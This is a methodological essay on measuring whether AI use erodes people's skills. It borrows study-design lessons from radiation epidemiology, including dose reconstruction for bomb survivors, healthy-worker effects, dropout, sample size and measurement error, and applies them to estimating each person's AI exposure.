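Some populations have too few non-users of AI left to form a good comparison group. Stephenson and Armstrong, in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, describe a 2026 survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. Of those students, 95% used AI and 94% used it for assessed work. That leaves about 50 non-users, too few for a detailed comparison.

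Non-users are more common elsewhere, but they can differ from other students. St. Olaf College's *Generative AI Usage in Education Infographic* (2026) shows that 28% of students at the American college had not used generative AI during the school year, and that students in the humanities and interdisciplinary subjects were the least likely to use it. Simply comparing users with non-users there would partly mean comparing science students with humanities students. Non-users may also have ambient exposure, for instance if their teachers set different work because other students have chatbots.

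Radiation researchers look at whether risk rises with dose, and seldom rely on a completely unexposed group. This works even when everyone has had some exposure, as long as some people have had much more than others. A study of AI could likewise compare heavy users with light ones. Advance HE's *What incoming students actually know about AI* suggests that light users are plentiful, since 48% of the students who used AI had tried only one or two applications and had not made a habit of it. Only 4% were "power users", so a study would have to seek them out, much as the Life Span Study concentrated on people who had been close to the explosions.

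A comparison of heavy and light users can show whether more use does more harm, but it may miss harm that a little use is enough to cause. Suppose each weekly hour of use lowers a score by half a point. People who use AI for 11 hours a week will then score 5 points lower than people who use it for one. But if the first weekly hour does all the damage, the two groups will have the same score even though both have been harmed.

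Researchers can also compare students who use AI in different ways. Advance HE puts 31% of student users in a group that asks AI to explain and summarise but not to write, and 18% in a group whose members all use it to draft or rewrite their work. Comparing these groups may be more informative than comparing total hours of use, since the short trials suggest that asking for answers does more damage than asking for explanations. Researchers may also be able to compare different skills in the same person. If a student uses AI for essays but never for statistics, and only the essays get worse, a general loss of motivation is a less likely explanation.

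People who will adopt AI later are another possible comparison group. They are probably more like current users than people who refuse AI altogether are, but they are unexposed only until they start using it. If everyone in a company has the tool within a year, this comparison can't detect an effect that takes three years to appear.

Researchers could create an unexposed group by asking people to give up AI, but committed users may refuse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. The experiment missed some developers and tasks, and METR thinks AI's benefits could be much greater for these. Developers who returned from its original study finished their work an estimated 18% faster with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR is now changing the design. A trial of skill loss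 could have the same weakness, because the people who depend most on AI are probably the least willing to spend a year without it.

### Why workers look healthier than everyone else

Radiation workers die at lower rates than the general public. In *Mortality and cancer incidence following occupational radiation exposure*, Muirhead, O'Hagan and colleagues (2009) studied 174,541 British workers and found that their death rate was 81% of the national rate for all causes and 84% for cancer. Within the cohort, deaths from cancer rose with dose, so radiation had not protected them.

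The explanation is the *healthy worker effect*. People have to be reasonably well to get and keep a job, whereas the general public includes people too ill to work. Adjusting for social class did not remove the gap, so Muirhead and colleagues mainly compared workers who had received different doses with each other. They also ignored the first two years after a worker's first exposure when they studied leukaemia, and the first ten for other cancers. They did this partly because radiation takes time to cause cancer, and partly because the healthy worker effect is especially strong soon after people start work.

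The French part of INWORKS includes a convenient comparison group, the workers with a recorded dose of zero. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* (Laurent, Samson and colleagues, 2022) found a strong healthy worker effect among 80,348 employees. Of these, 32% had a recorded dose of zero, and they had worked for the same companies and worn the same badges as the others.

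A similar bias probably affects studies of AI. People whose employers provide AI tools may be better educated than the average adult, so comparing them with the general public could make AI seem to improve their thinking. The clearest sign of this bias would be a large advantage on the first test, before the tool has had time to make a difference. Comparing heavy and light users in the same company would remove some of the bias, but not all of it, because employees who choose to use AI heavily may differ in other ways from colleagues who don't.

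### People who leave

The healthy worker effect can continue after people have been hired. If workers in poor health leave early, those who stay long enough to accumulate high doses will be the healthiest, and radiation will look safer than it is. Epidemiologists call this the *healthy worker survivor effect*. One way to deal with it is to compare people who have worked for similar lengths of time. Muirhead and colleagues note that this adjustment considerably increased the estimated cancer risk in an earlier study of nuclear workers in 15 countries, but that a similar adjustment tended to reduce the estimate from their own data. Researchers therefore can't assume they know in advance which way this bias runs.

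Employees harmed by an AI assistant could easily leave the company before researchers test them. For example, some programmers might become unable to fix their own code, get poor reviews and resign. A study that tested only current staff would miss the harm to them. This bias would show up as lower scores among leavers than among stayers on the last test that both groups took. Researchers can limit it by following people after they leave, as INWORKS did, but a skills test requires the person's cooperation, unlike a search of a death registry.

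Researchers should also keep participants who stop using AI. *Living with AI Companions* kept people who had given up the chatbot, but recorded their use at the follow-up as zero. That is accurate for current use, but it would understate the dose over the whole year for someone who used the chatbot every night for ten months and then quit.

Dropping out of the study itself is a bigger problem for AI research than it has been for radiation research. About 1% of British radiation workers refused to be in the registry that Muirhead and colleagues used, and Laurent and colleagues lost track of 0.5% of the French cohort. Studies that depend on surveys lose a much larger share of their participants. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 participants, or 85%, completed three weeks, and 133 answered another survey four weeks later. Only 439 of the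 1,182 Character.AI users, or 37%, came back after a year.

The number of people who drop out of a study matters less than whether they differ from those who stay. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a one-year follow-up that 114 of 149 eligible people completed, a respectable 76.5%. Those who completed it were older (by 0.80 standard deviations), less impulsive (by 0.55) and less likely to have reported a mental-health condition than those who dropped out. These differences are large, and impulsive people might well be more prone to dependence. Both groups started with similar scores for dependence on AI, which is mildly reassuring. However, the researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether it was more common among those who dropped out.

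Selective dropout can distort a result. In a hypothetical group of heavy users, half lose 10 points on a skills test and half lose none, so the true average loss is 5 points. If 80% of the unaffected people but only 40% of the affected ones return for the final test, the average loss among those who return will be 3.3 points. Enrolling ten times as many people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

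### A three-wave study of AI use

Several of these problems appear together in a pilot study at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. The share who said they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 73%, and the share who said they could check the answers fell from 86% to 68%. Hümmer and colleagues discuss these falls as possible signs of skill erosion.

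The sample was small, and its members changed between rounds. There were 21 people in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, so at least 15 people must have joined for the second round and at least 13 must have left before the third. Women made up a third of the second round and 61% of the third. The share of students rose from 43% in the first round to about 61% in the later ones. The study compares the average of each round, not the change in each person, so the average could fall just because different people answered.

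Chance could also explain the fall in confidence. The drop from 90% to 73% is a change from 18 of 20 people to 16 of 22. Treating the two rounds as separate groups gives a rough 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 40.

A fall in confidence does not necessarily mean a fall in ability. People may become less confident because they have lost a skill, or because seeing a chatbot make mistakes has taught them to be more careful. Hümmer and colleagues also measured accuracy, using four mathematical problems that ranged from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under constraints. The overall share of correct answers changed little, from 75.0% in the first round to 76.1% in the second and 72.3% in the third.

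But participants could use ChatGPT on these problems, so the scores do not measure unaided performance. By the third round, 64% of those who answered the question said they had used it on the hardest problem. People could also skip problems. In the second round, 31 people answered the easiest problem and only 15 answered the hardest, which inflated that round's total score. Giving each problem equal weight changes the three scores to about 75%, 72% and 73%.

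Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group, that changes in who took part could explain the patterns, and that it cannot establish a cause. The study is useful evidence of how quickly AI became a daily habit in one institution, but it can't show whether anyone lost a skill.

Following the same people over time does not require a large budget. *Perceived support from AI health tools and exercise adherence among university students* enrolled 684 students and matched 438 of them across three surveys. It also compared the students who dropped out with those who stayed, and found no significant difference in age or body mass index. The study examined exercise rather than harm from AI, but a study of skills could use the same procedure and add a supervised test without AI.

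### How many people a study needs

INWORKS needed so many people because the effect it was looking for is small. Its estimated excess relative rate for death from solid cancer is 0.52 per gray, and its members received an average of 17.7 milligray, or 0.0177 gray. Multiplying the two gives the average increase in the death rate:

0.52 × 0.0177 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

This suggests that radiation caused very roughly 250 of the 28,089 deaths from solid cancer. The 90% confidence interval for the excess relative rate, 0.27 to 0.77, corresponds to between about 130 and 380 deaths. The calculation is crude because it assumes everyone received the average dose and ignores when they received it.

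A comparison with the general public could not have found an increase this small. Among the British workers, the healthy worker effect lowered the death rate from cancer by 16%, about seventeen times as much as radiation raised it in INWORKS. Even without that bias, the number of deaths in a group this large would vary by around 170 through chance. INWORKS can detect the effect because some workers had much higher doses than others, and at 0.1 gray the expected increase in the death rate is about 5%.

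A study of skills compares average scores instead of counting deaths, so it needs a different calculation. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the formula gives about 6,270 people per group.

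A difference that small, three-quarters of a point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, would be impossible to notice in one person. But suppose scores follow a bell curve and people fail if they score more than one standard deviation below the original average. Lowering every score by 0.05 standard deviations would then cause about 12,000 more failures per million people tested.

Researchers must also enrol enough people to allow for dropout. The table uses two return rates from studies of AI use, the 76.5% from *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* and 16.3% from a survey of American adults that Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*.

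| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People needed per group at the end | Total to enrol if 76.5% return | Total to enrol if 16.3% return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.74 | 29 | 76 | 360 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,100 | 19,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 16,400 | 77,000 |

The difference in the top row is about the size of the one Shen and Tamkin found on their programming quiz, which is why a trial with 52 engineers could detect it. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people, so a study designed to find large short-term effects may be far too small to find modest lasting ones.

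Finding enough heavy users adds to the cost. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, 10.3% used generative AI every day. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 61,000 adults to find 6,270 daily users, and more to allow for dropout. Recruiting through workplaces or universities where heavy use is common would be cheaper, but the comparison group would need to be light users from the same places.

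A good baseline test can reduce the number of people needed, because it accounts for much of the variation between people that has nothing to do with AI. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the baseline cuts the requirement from about 6,270 to 3,200 people per group. The 0.7 is an assumption, but a plausible one for two forms of the same test.

Longer follow-up helps too, especially when the outcome is an event such as developing dependence, because cases accumulate each year. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) added ten years of follow-up to the registry of British radiation workers. Their estimate of the cancer risk was more precise than that of Muirhead and colleagues, even though they analysed slightly fewer people.

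For an AI study with a limited budget, keeping people enrolled is probably a better use of money than recruiting more of them. Enrolling 77,000 people and losing 84% would leave about as many final scores as enrolling 16,400 and losing 24%. But researchers would not know whether AI had harmed the more than 64,000 people lost from the larger study.

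## Estimating how much AI each person has used

Keeping people in a study is of little use unless researchers also know how much exposure each person has had. The survivors of the atomic bombings had no personal radiation monitors, and biological measurements were few and very noisy, according to Cullings (2017) in *DS02R1*, a talk on the latest revision of the survivors' doses. Researchers worked out the doses years later from interviews, maps and physics. Epidemiologists call this *dose reconstruction*, and anyone studying people who have already used AI for years will need some version of it.

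### From the bomb to the organ

To calculate a survivor's dose, researchers start with the number and energy of the gamma rays and neutrons the bomb released. They then work out how much of this radiation reached the ground at the survivor's distance from the explosion, since air scatters and absorbs it. They subtract what hills and buildings blocked. Finally, they account for how the survivor's body partly shields its deeper organs, which gives a separate dose for each organ.

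Buildings made a large difference because most survivors near the explosions were indoors. *Development of A-Bomb Survivor Dosimetry* (Kerr, 1998) counts detailed records for 20,359 survivors in Hiroshima, 69% of whom had been inside Japanese-style houses. The houses were alike enough to model, and three floor plans covered about 90% of single-family homes in the two cities. American researchers built replicas in the Nevada desert and measured how much radiation got inside during nuclear tests. In 1962 they repeated the measurements with a bare reactor on a 465-metre tower. They used the results to derive formulas based on nine facts about each survivor's surroundings, such as the size of the house and whether the person was near a window facing the bomb.

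Interviewers collected those facts in *shielding histories*, which they compiled from 1951 in Nagasaki and from 1954 in Hiroshima. Each history recorded where a person had been and what surrounded them, often with drawings of the house and those around it. Kamiya and colleagues report that researchers also asked whether people had been sitting or standing and which way they had been facing.

*The Origin of DS86* (Kaul, 1998) gives the dose at each stage for a hypothetical survivor in a house 1,485 metres from the hypocentre in Hiroshima. The table compares two successive sets of estimates, T65D (Tentative 1965 Doses) and DS86 (Dosimetry System 1986). Each figure is the sum of the gamma-ray and neutron doses, in grays.

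| Where | T65D | DS86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the open | 0.360 | 0.526 |
| Inside the house | 0.244 | 0.312 |
| In the bone marrow | 0.140 | 0.245 |

Under DS86, the house stopped about 40% of the radiation, and the body stopped about a fifth of what was left before it reached the marrow.

Researchers put most of their effort into the people with the highest doses. According to Kerr, they calculated DS86 doses directly for 24,594 people, gave about 36,000 others the average dose for people in similar surroundings, and assigned a dose of zero to 45,405 who had been more than about 2.6 kilometres away. The remaining 9,024 had no estimate, mostly because they had been in places that were hard to model, such as concrete buildings, air-raid shelters and streetcars. A study of AI could likewise interview heavy users at length, ask light users a few questions, and leave a dose blank when the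 records are too poor to estimate it.

### Why the estimates changed

Researchers made little use of their first estimates of survivors' radiation doses, from 1957, but relied on the 1965 estimates, called T65D, throughout the 1970s. T65D multiplied the dose a survivor would have received in the open by the fraction that passed through the building, and later also by the fraction that reached the organ. It was based mainly on measurements from weapons tests, which was a problem for Hiroshima because nobody ever fired another bomb of that type.

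Kaul recounts that a 1978 analysis of the survivors suggested neutrons were far more effective at causing leukaemia than scientists had supposed. This alarmed Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which saw the finding as a constraint on its development of nuclear weapons. The laboratory investigated the T65D doses behind the analysis and publicly disputed them in 1980. Its objection proved largely right. T65D had not allowed properly for the humidity in the two cities, which weakens neutrons, and DS86 cut the estimated neutron dose to the hypothetical survivor's marrow by almost 90%.

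DS86 used computers to model how the radiation passed through air, walls and tissue. It raised the estimated total dose to the same survivor's marrow by 75%, mostly because its estimate of gamma radiation in the open air was higher. T65D had also overestimated how much radiation passed through houses and underestimated how much passed through the body, and Kerr notes that for most organs these two errors largely cancelled out. A reconstructed dose can therefore look reasonable even when several of the estimates behind it are wrong.

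The next system, DS02 (Dosimetry System 2002), followed a dispute over neutron measurements in Hiroshima. Its developers recalculated the bombs' output and the heights at which they exploded. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* reports that neither individual doses nor estimated cancer risks changed greatly.

The 2017 revision, DS02R1, kept most of the physics and corrected the information about people. Researchers returned to the original questionnaires from 1949 to 1963 and chose the most reliable record of each person's location. The paper on the revision, *DS02R1* (2017), explains that early data-processing equipment had cut digits off the map coordinates, which the researchers could now restore. They also used aerial photographs taken before the bombings to correct distortions in the American military maps from the war. With digital maps of the terrain, they estimated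 how much the hills had shielded every survivor. Earlier systems had done this only for limited groups.

*RERF modifies estimated dose of exposure, no change made in risk assessment* (Tanaka, 2013) reports that RERF recalculated the doses of 81,873 survivors using more accurate locations. Doses rose by at least 10 millisieverts (about 0.01 gray for gamma rays) for 4,119 people and fell by at least that much for 9,815. For 150 people, the dose changed by 500 millisieverts or more. The estimated risk for the whole group hardly changed, but the doses assigned to some individuals had been badly wrong for decades.

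None of this would have been possible if researchers had kept only the finished doses, because they could not interview people who had since died, even though they could redo the physics at any time. The categories into which earlier staff had sorted the interviews were a poor substitute for the originals. To save money, the developers of DS86 reused categories made for T65D, which ignored any neighbouring house more than two house-heights away. Kaul points out that a house farther away could still have blocked gamma rays if it stood directly between the survivor and the bomb. The categories did not separate people who had such a house in the way from those who did not, so researchers had to go back to the drawings to tell them apart.

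### Workers who wore dosimeters

Researchers who study nuclear workers have a much easier task because the workers wore *dosimeters*, small devices that record radiation. Laurent and colleagues obtained annual readings from chest dosimeters for every French nuclear worker from 1950 to 2014, so they didn't have to rely on workers' memories of their exposure.

The researchers still had to convert the readings to a common scale and correct for the conditions at each site. Over the years, French laboratories had changed the type of dosimeter, the unit, and the depth of tissue at which they estimated the dose, from 3 millimetres to 10. A chest dosimeter also doesn't measure the dose to the liver or the marrow. *A Historical Survey of Key Epidemiological Studies of Ionizing Radiation Exposure* (Little, Bazyka and colleagues, 2024) notes that most older studies of nuclear workers used the recorded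 dose as a stand-in for the organ dose.

Records of AI use fall between these two cases. Many people have chat logs, which resemble dosimeter readings, but the logs are incomplete. They also record messages, while the effect on skills probably depends on how much practice the person missed.

### What an AI dose should include

There is no established way to measure a dose of AI. The short trials and the methods of radiation research suggest recording at least five facts about a person's use: which system and version they used, how often and for how long, for which tasks, how much of each task they handed over, and whether they tried the task themselves first.

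Which system a person used matters because two products can have very different effects even when they run on the same model, as the Turkish trial found with its ordinary chatbot and its tutor. Frequency and duration of use need separate questions. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) measured use on a five-point frequency scale and acknowledges that it could not distinguish one long, sophisticated session from several brief, shallow ones. It also defined AI so broadly that the researchers could not tell how capable the students' models were.

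The share of a task that a person hands over to AI is harder to measure, and counting messages could rank people in the wrong order. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) looked at conversations that produced a blog post or an article. The typical conversation took 13 exchanges in its chat and office products, but the typical session in Claude Code, which works more independently, had a single human prompt. Someone who sent one prompt probably did much less of the writing than someone who sent 13.

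Anthropic also has a classifier that scores, from 1 to 5, how much freedom the AI had to make decisions. This is different from how much of the task the person delegated. Translation gets one of the lowest scores because the original text largely determines the answer, yet a student of French who has Claude translate a whole passage gets no practice translating it. To study effects on skills, researchers would need to score how much of the task the person did.

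A chat log doesn't record what someone did before opening the chatbot, so researchers need other data to find out whether the person tried the task first. *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) describes data from a learning platform that logs students' reading, note-taking and writing alongside their use of AI. Earlier studies compared the platform's logs with eye-tracking and with students' spoken accounts of what they were thinking. On such a platform, researchers can see whether a student wrote a paragraph before asking for help. Elsewhere, having people keep a short diary may be the best option.

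### Why each skill needs its own dose

Radiation researchers use the dose to the bone marrow to study leukaemia and the dose to the stomach to study stomach cancer. For an adult in a house 1,200 metres from the hypocentre in Hiroshima, Kerr gives DS86 estimates of 0.66 gray to the breast, 0.63 to the marrow and 0.57 to the large intestine. Griffin, Paulbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Dosimetric Impact of a New Computational Voxel Phantom Series*, warn that the dose to the colon is not an appropriate substitute for the dose to the breast when estimating breast cancer risk.

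Separate dose estimates matter even more for skills than for organs. Gamma rays that reach the breast also reach the intestine, so the doses to the two organs differ only modestly. But someone who has a chatbot write all their emails and does all their bookkeeping without AI would have a large dose for writing and none for bookkeeping. Their total dose would not predict the loss of either skill very well.

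A simple dose for one year is the number of hours a person spends on tasks that they delegate completely. Suppose someone uses AI for 10 hours a week over 48 weeks, and spends 60% of that time on wholly delegated tasks:

10 × 48 × 0.60 = 288 delegated hours a year

A second person also uses AI for 10 hours a week but spends only 10% of the time on delegated tasks, and the rest asking for explanations or checking their own work. All the figures in this comparison are invented:

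| | First user | Second user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total hours a year | 480 | 480 |
| Share of time on delegated tasks | 60% | 10% |
| Delegated hours | 288 | 48 |
| Delegated hours of bookkeeping | 20 | 48 |

An app that reported only screen time would make these two people look identical, even though the first has six times the second's dose of delegation. But the second has more than twice the first's dose for bookkeeping, because the first mostly delegates emails.

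Researchers should estimate the share of delegation separately for each task, and again whenever the person's habits or tools change. If a third of the first user's time with AI, or 160 hours, goes on bookkeeping, applying the overall share of 60% gives a bookkeeping dose of 96 delegated hours, almost five times the true figure of 20. DS86's developers gave up T65D's simple multiplication for a similar reason. The energy and direction of the radiation changed with distance, so a fixed set of shielding factors could not suit every location.

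Delegated hours also work badly for agents that run unattended. Suppose an employee used to spend four hours writing a monthly report and now spends two minutes asking an agent to do it. Time spent with the app would give a dose of two minutes, but the employee has lost four hours of practice. Researchers could instead count the time the person would otherwise have spent on the task. They would then have to guess what the person would have done without AI, and some people would never have written the report.

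Nor does anyone know how much weight to give each kind of use. An hour of delegating work to AI may do less damage if the person has first made a serious attempt at the work. Radiation researchers face the same question with neutrons, which do more damage per gray than gamma rays. They usually multiply the neutron dose by 10 before adding it to the gamma-ray dose, although Little and colleagues explain that survivors received so few neutrons that their data are a poor guide to the right number. Researchers store the two doses separately so they can change the weight later. AI researchers could likewise record delegation, hints and explanations separately.

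### Personal and ambient exposure

All of these measures concern personal exposure, which Parikh and colleagues propose describing along five dimensions. *Access* is whether a person has the devices, connection and technical ability to use AI. *Tool portfolio* is which systems they use and how they reach them. *Intensity* is how often and how long they use AI, and whether their use is rising or falling. *Purpose* is what they use it for, such as work, health or companionship. *Dependency* is how much they rely on it and how acceptable the people around them find that reliance.

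Access shows whether someone could have been exposed at a given time, which helps when their memory is vague. Tools, intensity and purpose correspond closely to the first three of the five facts above. The share of a task handed over and whether the person tried the task alone first are additions, which matter more for a study of lost skills than for the health studies that Parikh and colleagues mainly have in mind.

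Dependency, like hours of use, cannot be both the dose and the outcome in the same study. A study of whether AI makes people dependent should therefore build its dose only from measures such as hours, tools and types of conversation. In a study of skills, heavy use may cause dependency, so measuring dependency at the start would be safer than measuring it halfway through.

Ambient exposure is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a person's own chat log. For example, two trainee accountants who never use chatbots both have a personal dose of zero. But if one works at a firm that still gives trainees simple accounts to reconcile, and the other at a firm that has automated them, the second trainee gets less practice. A study could record which tasks each workplace or school has given to AI, when it did so, and whether this has changed what people learn or are expected to do unaided.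 A person's ambient exposure would then change when they moved between institutions.

Kamiya and colleagues explain that RERF's dose estimates for survivors also leave out *residual radiation*, which came from fallout and from soil and buildings that the bombs had made radioactive. Estimating it would have required records of where people went, what they ate and what they breathed in the days afterwards. RERF considers the omission acceptable because residual doses were probably much smaller than initial doses and unlikely to differ much between people with high and low initial doses. Neither assumption is safe for AI. An employer's automation may take away more of a trainee's practice than the trainee's own chatbot does, and firms that automate heavily may also have the heaviest users.

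### When the model changes

An hour of AI use in 2026 is a different exposure from an hour in 2023. A model that suggested a few lines of code may have been replaced by one that writes the whole program, so a person can delegate more work in the same number of hours. Parikh and colleagues call the exposure *non-stationary* for this reason. They add that newer models have surpassed those used in the most rigorous experiments.

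Model versions can change between measurements only a few months apart. One of Anthropic's reports used conversations from November 2025, most of which Anthropic says ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next report, which Anthropic (2026) published in March, used conversations from 5 to 12 February, the period in which it released Claude Opus 4.6. Any difference between the two samples could come from changes in people's habits, in the model, or in both.

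Researchers should store each person's hours of use separately for each version of a model and decide later how to combine them. They could compare versions by giving them all the same set of ordinary tasks and recording how much of it each completes without help. French researchers did something comparable when they corrected readings from different dosimeters, although a dosimeter measures one physical quantity, while a model can improve at coding without improving at bookkeeping.

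### Where to find past exposure

Chat logs are the most detailed source. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that such files include the text and time of each message and the model that answered. Researchers with these files can often tell which version someone used on a particular day several years ago.

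Even precise timestamps do not directly measure hours of use. Conversations in the *Bowling with ChatGPT* data had an average of 6 turns and spanned an average of 16.6 hours, presumably because people return to an old conversation the next day or the next month. Researchers would need a rule for excluding breaks, such as ignoring any gap of more than 30 minutes.

Logs also cover only some people. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people were willing to donate data but only about a third of those managed to do so, or roughly 27% overall. People who avoid AI don't appear in logs at all. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

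The survivors' interviews are an encouraging precedent for asking people about their past AI use. Kaul reports that 88 survivors described their location and shielding twice, eight years apart, and the two accounts gave the same dose for over 60% of them. But the survivors were recalling a single memorable moment. It is probably harder to recall a routine, such as how often one used a chatbot in the spring of 2024. Interviewers could help by asking about particular jobs, courses or exams, and by showing people a calendar of when well-known products came out.

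People may also hide some uses. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) warns that students might not admit to uses they see as inappropriate, although its survey results broadly agreed with usage logs from other studies. People's reports of their AI use over a short period can be quite accurate. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), allowing students to use AI raised the share who did so by 65.9 percentage points based on their ChatGPT account data and by 60.9 points based on their own reports.

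The main sources have different gaps:

| Source | What it can supply | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat logs | Times, text and often the model version | Other services, deleted chats and work done beforehand |
| Device tracking | Time in each app, across rival services | The task, and AI features inside other software |
| Employer records | Who had access to which tool, and when | Use at home or on personal accounts |
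| Interviews and diaries | Tasks, purposes, and whether people tried first | Exact times and forgotten or embarrassing uses |
| Release calendars | Which versions were available on a given date | Which version a particular person used |

The last gap matters because people using the same company's products on the same day may be using different models. Anthropic found that its Opus models handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products, so inferring the model version from the date alone would often give the wrong one.

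These sources are most useful together. A researcher could use employer records to find out when someone got a tool, logs to estimate how often they used it, and an interview to learn what they still did themselves. Anthropic has combined two of them by linking about 9,700 survey responses to a sample of up to 20 sessions per person. That sample shows the mix of things people do with Claude, but it can't give a total dose because it leaves out their use of other companies' products.

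Researchers should also test the whole method on some people whose AI use is known in detail. Radiation researchers checked their dose calculations against quartz in tiles and bricks from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which stores energy from gamma rays and releases it as light when heated. A few hundred volunteers could keep complete logs of their AI use for a year and then answer the same questions as everyone else. The section "Allowing for errors in the estimates of use" covers how to handle the remaining errors.

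### What to store now

Omitting digits from the survivors' map coordinates saved little and caused trouble half a century later. A study that stores only "uses AI daily" or "10 hours a week" risks similar trouble. It should keep the time of each session, the product, the model version, any settings that change how the model behaves, people's original answers and the exact wording of the questions.

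Keeping the text of conversations is more difficult because it can be extremely private. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers built a tool that analyses donated chat histories and saves labels, times and other summary data, but no text. This protects participants, but it has the same drawback as the categories that DS86 inherited. If the labels don't distinguish requests for hints from requests for answers, researchers who later need that distinction cannot go back and check.

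As a compromise, researchers could keep labels and times for everyone, and the full text only for a small random sample who agree to it. They could also ask participants to keep their own exported files, so that a new classifier could run on participants' computers years later. In either case, researchers should store the classifier and its instructions with the labels. If a newer classifier finds more delegation, they will need to run both on the same conversations to tell whether people's behaviour has changed.

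Schools and employers would need to keep dated records of which tasks they gave to AI and which tools they allowed, since ambient exposure will be almost impossible to reconstruct from people's memories. Developers would need to keep a public record of when each version became available, in which products and to which customers.

Ideally, developers would also preserve old models. To check their calculations for Hiroshima, radiation researchers had to build a replica of the bomb and measure the radiation it released. If a developer deletes a model, nobody will be able to measure how much of a bookkeeper's job it could have done in 2026. Where keeping the model is impractical, the developer could at least save its responses to a fixed set of everyday tasks.

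## Allowing for errors in the estimates of use

Some of the doses researchers calculate from logs, interviews and employer records will be wrong, however careful they are. Depending on their pattern, errors of the same size can hide a real harm, make the estimate of it less precise, or make a harmless tool look harmful.

A simple model shows why. Let Y be the points a person loses on an unaided skills test over a year, X the true number of hours a week they delegate to AI, and Z the number in the researchers' records:

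Y = α + βX + e

Here α is the loss at a dose of zero, β is the extra loss for each weekly hour, and e covers everything else that affects the score. Researchers want to know β, but they have Z instead of X. In the examples that follow, β is half a point. That value and all the other AI doses and effects are invented.

### Misremembered hours

When researchers ask people how many hours they delegated last year, some will guess too high and others too low. If the guesses scatter at random around the truth, this is *classical error*: Z = X + U, where U is a mistake unrelated to the true hours or the test score. An analysis that treats Z as the true dose will, on average, estimate a slope of λβ instead of β, where:

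λ = Var(X) ÷ [Var(X) + Var(U)]

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. λ is the *reliability* of the records, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between people. If true hours and mistakes both have a standard deviation of 5, λ is 25 ÷ (25 + 25) = 0.5. The study will then estimate a loss of a quarter of a point per hour, half the true figure.

Suppose people delegate 10 hours a week on average. Someone who reports 20 is more likely to have guessed too high than too low. With a reliability of 0.5, people who report 20 have actually delegated about 15. They lose only 2.5 points more than people who report 10, even though the two groups' reports differ by 10 hours.

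Classical error also makes the effect harder to detect. The sample size a study needs is roughly inversely proportional to the squared correlation between measured dose and outcome. A reliability of 0.5 halves that squared correlation, so a study that would need 6,000 people with perfectly measured doses would need about 12,000.

### Department averages

A company may know how much each department uses AI but not how much each employee does. If researchers give all employees their department's average, the true doses scatter around the recorded one. This is *Berkson error*: X = Z + V, where V is the gap between a person's hours and the average. Putting this into the model gives:

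Y = α + βZ + (βV + e)

The slope is still β, so the estimate is right on average. But the gaps between each person's hours and the department average add noise, which reduces the study's power. If half the variation in hours is between people in the same department, using averages loses that half, and the study again needs about twice as many people.

*Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* (Stram, Preston and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident. If researchers know the average dose on each island well, they can assign it to every inhabitant without biasing the slope of the dose-response line. A study of AI use could assign each employee their department's average in the same way, but those averages have to be accurate too. If the sales staff mostly use personal accounts that the company can't see, all of them will be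 assigned a dose that is too low.

The slope also stays unbiased only if harm rises in a straight line with dose. If harm starts at 15 hours a week, a department that averages 10 may include several people above 15. Their losses would make 10 hours look harmful when it isn't.

### Correcting what people remember

Researchers can correct for classical error by replacing each person's reported dose with the true dose they would expect from someone who gave that report. Stram and colleagues describe this method, *regression substitution*, as the most widely used correction for measurement error in epidemiology. If hours and mistakes both follow a bell curve, the expected dose is:

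E(X | Z) = μ + λ(Z − μ)

where μ is the average dose. With an average of 10 hours and a reliability of 0.5, a report of 20 becomes 15, and a report of 4 becomes 7.

This works as long as a person's reported hours would not help predict their test score if we already knew their true hours. The average loss among people who gave the same report is then α plus β times their average true hours. Using these average true hours as the doses in effect turns classical error into Berkson error and brings the estimated slope back to half a point.

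Dividing the estimate by the reliability, λ, does not restore the lost power. If λ is 0.5, an estimate of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1 becomes 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, so the evidence that there is any effect is no stronger. The correction also depends on knowing λ. If the true loss is 0.5 points per hour and λ is 0.3, researchers who assume λ is 0.5 will estimate a loss of 0.3 points per hour.

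### One classifier for everyone

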